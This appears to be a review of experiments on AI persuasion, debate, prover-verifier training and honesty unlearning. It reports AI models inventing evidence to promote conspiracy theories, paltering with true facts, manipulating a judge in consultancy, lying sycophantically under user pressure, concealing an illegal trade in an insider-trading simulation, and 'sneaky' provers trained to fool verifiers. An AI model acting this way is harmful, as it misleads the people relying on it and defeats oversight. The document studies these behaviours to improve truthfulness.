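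The researchers tried this on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Halving their scores gives the gap between the two probabilities, which is easier to interpret.

| What the judge heard | Score | Gap in belief between true and false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One written argument | 1.23 | 61 points |
| One consultant, whom the judge could question | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
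| Two debaters | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

With no speaker, the score reflects only what the judge already believed about the problem. So most of the truth advantage in these debates came from the judge's own knowledge. Debate added 7 to 9 points to that advantage, and a single argument added nothing.

The consultants left the judge far worse off than no argument would have. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that a conversation gives the model more chances to manipulate the judge. They may be right, but the prompts also differed, which may explain some of the damage. The consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their answer or their arguments were correct, while the models that gave single arguments or debated were asked for a plausible reading of the question that would make the answer right.

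The researchers also found, as Khan and colleagues did, that more capable debaters had a larger truth advantage. The same was true of models that wrote a single argument. However, the researchers measured capability using the same judge probabilities as the score, so part of this correlation may come from that overlap.

### Telling a model to use only true claims

A developer's easiest option is to ask the model to be accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on American adults who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with a starting belief between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory, usually for five or six minutes, and people rated their belief again.

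The first study used a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard model. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. The third study also used the standard model, but the prompt required it to always argue accurately and truthfully while still trying to persuade.

| Model and instruction | People | Arguing for the theory raised belief by | Arguing against it lowered belief by | Truth advantage |
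|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, free to invent | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| Standard, free to invent | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | +6.4 |

The last column treats arguing against a theory as arguing for the truth, which is a fair approximation because an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The differences in the first two rows may be due to chance, so truth had no detectable advantage on average when the model was free to lie. However, arguing against a theory produced more very large changes of mind. In the first study, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made no difference, as both versions of the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

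The third row is the best evidence so far for shaping persuasion instead of suppressing it. The accuracy instruction reduced the model's power to argue for these theories by more than 60%, but only slightly reduced its power to argue against them. If a developer had instead halved the standard model's effect on people's beliefs, it would have raised belief by 6.0 points and lowered it by 6.5, leaving a truth advantage of half a point.

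Costello and colleagues call the third study exploratory because they didn't register its analysis in advance. Its participants were also about ten years younger on average than those in the other two studies, though age didn't reliably predict how much people changed their minds.

About half of the improvement from the instruction came from GPT-4o abandoning the side it was supposed to defend. The model didn't promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was told to. The researchers read 60 of these and found that it often drifted into arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction, the truth advantage was 3.1 points.

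If an instruction to be accurate makes a model stop arguing, that is welcome in a chatbot, but in a debate it would be another case of a debater refusing its side. A developer who gave debaters this instruction would therefore have to check how often they stop arguing.

### Misleading people with true facts

The instruction reduced the share of clearly false claims in the model's arguments for a theory from 22.8% to 5.9%, but belief in the theories still rose. When the model argued for a theory with accurate claims, its effect was 64% as large as when it was free to invent them.

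Even when the model could lie, most of what it said was true. In the first two studies, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model arguing that aircraft secretly spray the public with chemicals might truthfully say that governments have experimented with seeding clouds, but leave out that the trails behind aircraft are condensation.

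Paltering also limits how much verifiable evidence helps the judge, because a debater can mislead with genuine quotes. Khan and colleagues' quotation tool applied equally to both sides, as did the word limits in Kenton and colleagues' training. Such rules help the truth only to the extent that false arguments rely more than true ones on what the rules block.

Costello's team then tested four newer models with 1,272 people, again allowing the models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1, and Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5. Gemini 3 Pro moved people more toward the truth, raising belief by 16.1 points and lowering it by 25.3. It was also the least accurate of the three when arguing for the theories, with 88.6% of its claims false, compared with 40.7% of Claude's. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion,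 but this pattern fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that instructing a chatbot to make facts up didn't make it more persuasive.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations and usually argued against it, so people who were supposed to hear the case for a theory ended up believing it 14.0 points less. A developer can therefore build a large truth advantage into a capable model, but most of GPT-5.2's advantage came from a behavioural limit, because it seldom made the false case at all.

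### Rewarding correct answers

Anyone who controls the prompt can delete an instruction to be accurate, so a developer could train the model for accuracy instead. The simplest way is to reward it for correct answers, whatever the reader thinks of the explanation. This reward creates no incentive to fool the reader, but also no incentive to explain the answer.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI this way on grade-school mathematics. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They did this reliably with solutions from before training, but became slower and less accurate as training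 went on.

Rewarding correctness can produce more true answers while making it harder for a hurried reader to tell true answers from false ones. Unlike debate, it also requires an answer key.

### Training against a saboteur

As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues trained one model in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, called the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that did the same. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture of solutions that included the latest sneaky ones, using the answer key to mark which were correct. Then they trained the two roles again.

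This comes close to training the truth advantage directly. The verifier learns to accept true solutions and reject false ones, and the helpful model learns to write solutions the verifier accepts. Over several rounds, the helpful model solved more problems, and people under the same time limit judged its solutions about as well at the end as at the start. The verifiers also became harder to fool. None of the attacks the researchers tried succeeded after the first round against a verifier about a hundredth of the main model's size, measured by training computation. A verifier a tenth that size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round.

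The method reduces accuracy, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. The final model solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correct answers solved about 80%. The method also depends on the verifier's size. A verifier 10,000 times smaller than the main model made training unstable, and one of equal size never became robust.

The sneaky solutions improved too. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones might contain only one, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of these, although the researchers warn that this test was a pilot with design flaws. The same weights produce both clear and sneaky solutions, depending only on the prompt, so a company that released the model would release both abilities.

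Elasky and colleagues object that this kind of training rewards readable reasoning instead of true conclusions, and that it lacks debate's second agent. The first objection is only partly fair, because the helpful model is rewarded for correct solutions, but it would hold if there were no answer key to check them against. The verifier does lack two opposing cases to compare, and Kirchner and colleagues say their method is closer to consultancy than to debate. This may be an advantage for ordinary use, since a chatbot's user also sees only one answer and the adversary is needed only during training.

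Later work suggests that the accuracy cost is avoidable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split the job between two models. One model, the solver, learns only to get the right answer. Another, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. When the researchers trained a single model with a method similar to the older one, it managed 22.3%. (They acknowledge that this model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.)

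These were small models, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. When the solver is wrong, the translator must keep the wrong answer and make it convincing, which is the same job a saboteur has. Kim and Lee's proof relies on an ideal verifier to reject the result, but a human reader who hasn't seen thousands of labelled fakes may accept it.

### Unlearning lies instead of arguments

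A developer could also leave a model's ability to argue intact and try to remove its tendency to say things it doesn't believe. Tang and Khanna tried this with their two models that lied under pressure to please the user, and measured both how often the models told the truth and how often they lied.

Before training, the two models gave the right answer under pressure only about 5% and 7% of the time. Training with Tang and Khanna's final method raised this to 73% and 49%, almost exactly the same as without pressure. An earlier version of the method, which trained towards the same honest answers, also reduced how often the models gave in when a user kept pushing back over three turns, from 77% to 3% for one model and from 54% to 10% for the other.

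Another of their results shows why developers shouldn't measure only how often a model lies. A standard unlearning method that only made false answers less likely reduced deception in one model to 2.5%, but under pressure the model still gave the right answer just 22% of the time. In most of the answers that Tang and Khanna audited, it had dropped the false statement but kept the flattering tone, telling users that their intuition was "so close" to the truth without giving them the answer.

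Even the final method leaves a model several ways to mislead. It targets statements that contradict what the model believes, so it has no effect on sincere mistakes. A model that misleads with technically true statements would also pass the tests, because the scoring rules didn't count saying that "some say" a false claim is true as deceptive. In a simulation of insider trading, none of the versions tested made a model less likely to conceal an illegal trade after making one.

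The trained models also became harder for a well-informed user to correct. On questions they couldn't answer by themselves, they agreed with a user's correct suggestion about 80% of the time before training and 25% to 30% of the time after it. They rejected false suggestions even more often, so this may be a good trade, but it makes the model's own knowledge matter more.

Nobody has tested whether people judge claims better after talking to a model trained this way. Debate training could also bring the deception back, since it can reward bluffing. A developer would probably have to make the model unlearn deception afterwards, and then check that it still argued well.

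### What could stand in for the opponent?

Judges in the debate experiments were more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but this doesn't show that releasing more persuasive chatbots would help. The debaters faced an opponent, while most people who use a chatbot hear only one speaker. In Costello's first two studies, truth gave a lone speaker no measurable advantage on average. If a developer wants the benefit of debate in ordinary use, something has to challenge the chatbot's claims as an opponent would.

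Users' ratings are too unreliable for a developer to tell from them whether a model is misleading people. In Costello's first study, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories 4.11 out of 5 for strength and the arguments against them 3.84. They also found the model that promoted the theory less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. Across all four studies, however, the ratings slightly favoured the model that argued against the theory.

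Jones and colleagues found that feedback from the world works better when it is available. A programmer, for example, can find out within minutes that a chatbot's code doesn't run. Someone who asks about a diet or a career may wait years to see the outcome, and may never know whether the advice caused it.

Having to answer to other people may help truth gain more than falsehood. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory moved private beliefs about as far as arguments against it, but raised that share by at most 8.8 points with any model, and even that rise may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people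 take more care over claims they might have to defend in public. However, these were mock posts, and people have no audience to answer to when they decide privately whether to take a chatbot's advice.

The most promising substitute is a second model that checks the first. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read a notice that it might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points, again to below its starting level.

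A useful checker, like a good opponent in a debate, talks people out of bad advice but not sound advice. In the fourth study, the corrective conversation reversed the effect of arguments people had heard for a theory but preserved the effect of arguments against one.

However, the researchers made the checker's job easy. They gave it the full transcript and the first model's instructions, which showed that the conversation was one-sided and which way it leaned. The written notice may have produced some of the effect, and the correction came straight after the deception. In ordinary use, a checker would have to identify which of millions of conversations needed correcting. It would also have to supply the context that a paltering model had left out, which is harder than rebutting false claims. If its developer rewarded it for changing people's minds, it might start to invent faults in good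 advice, as the trained critic did in mathematics.

A checker also has to be persuasive. The 19.2-point correction was larger than the effect of any argument it followed in the first three studies. A developer who made every model less persuasive would weaken the checker along with the model it was checking, making it harder to change the minds of people who had already heard a convincing false case.
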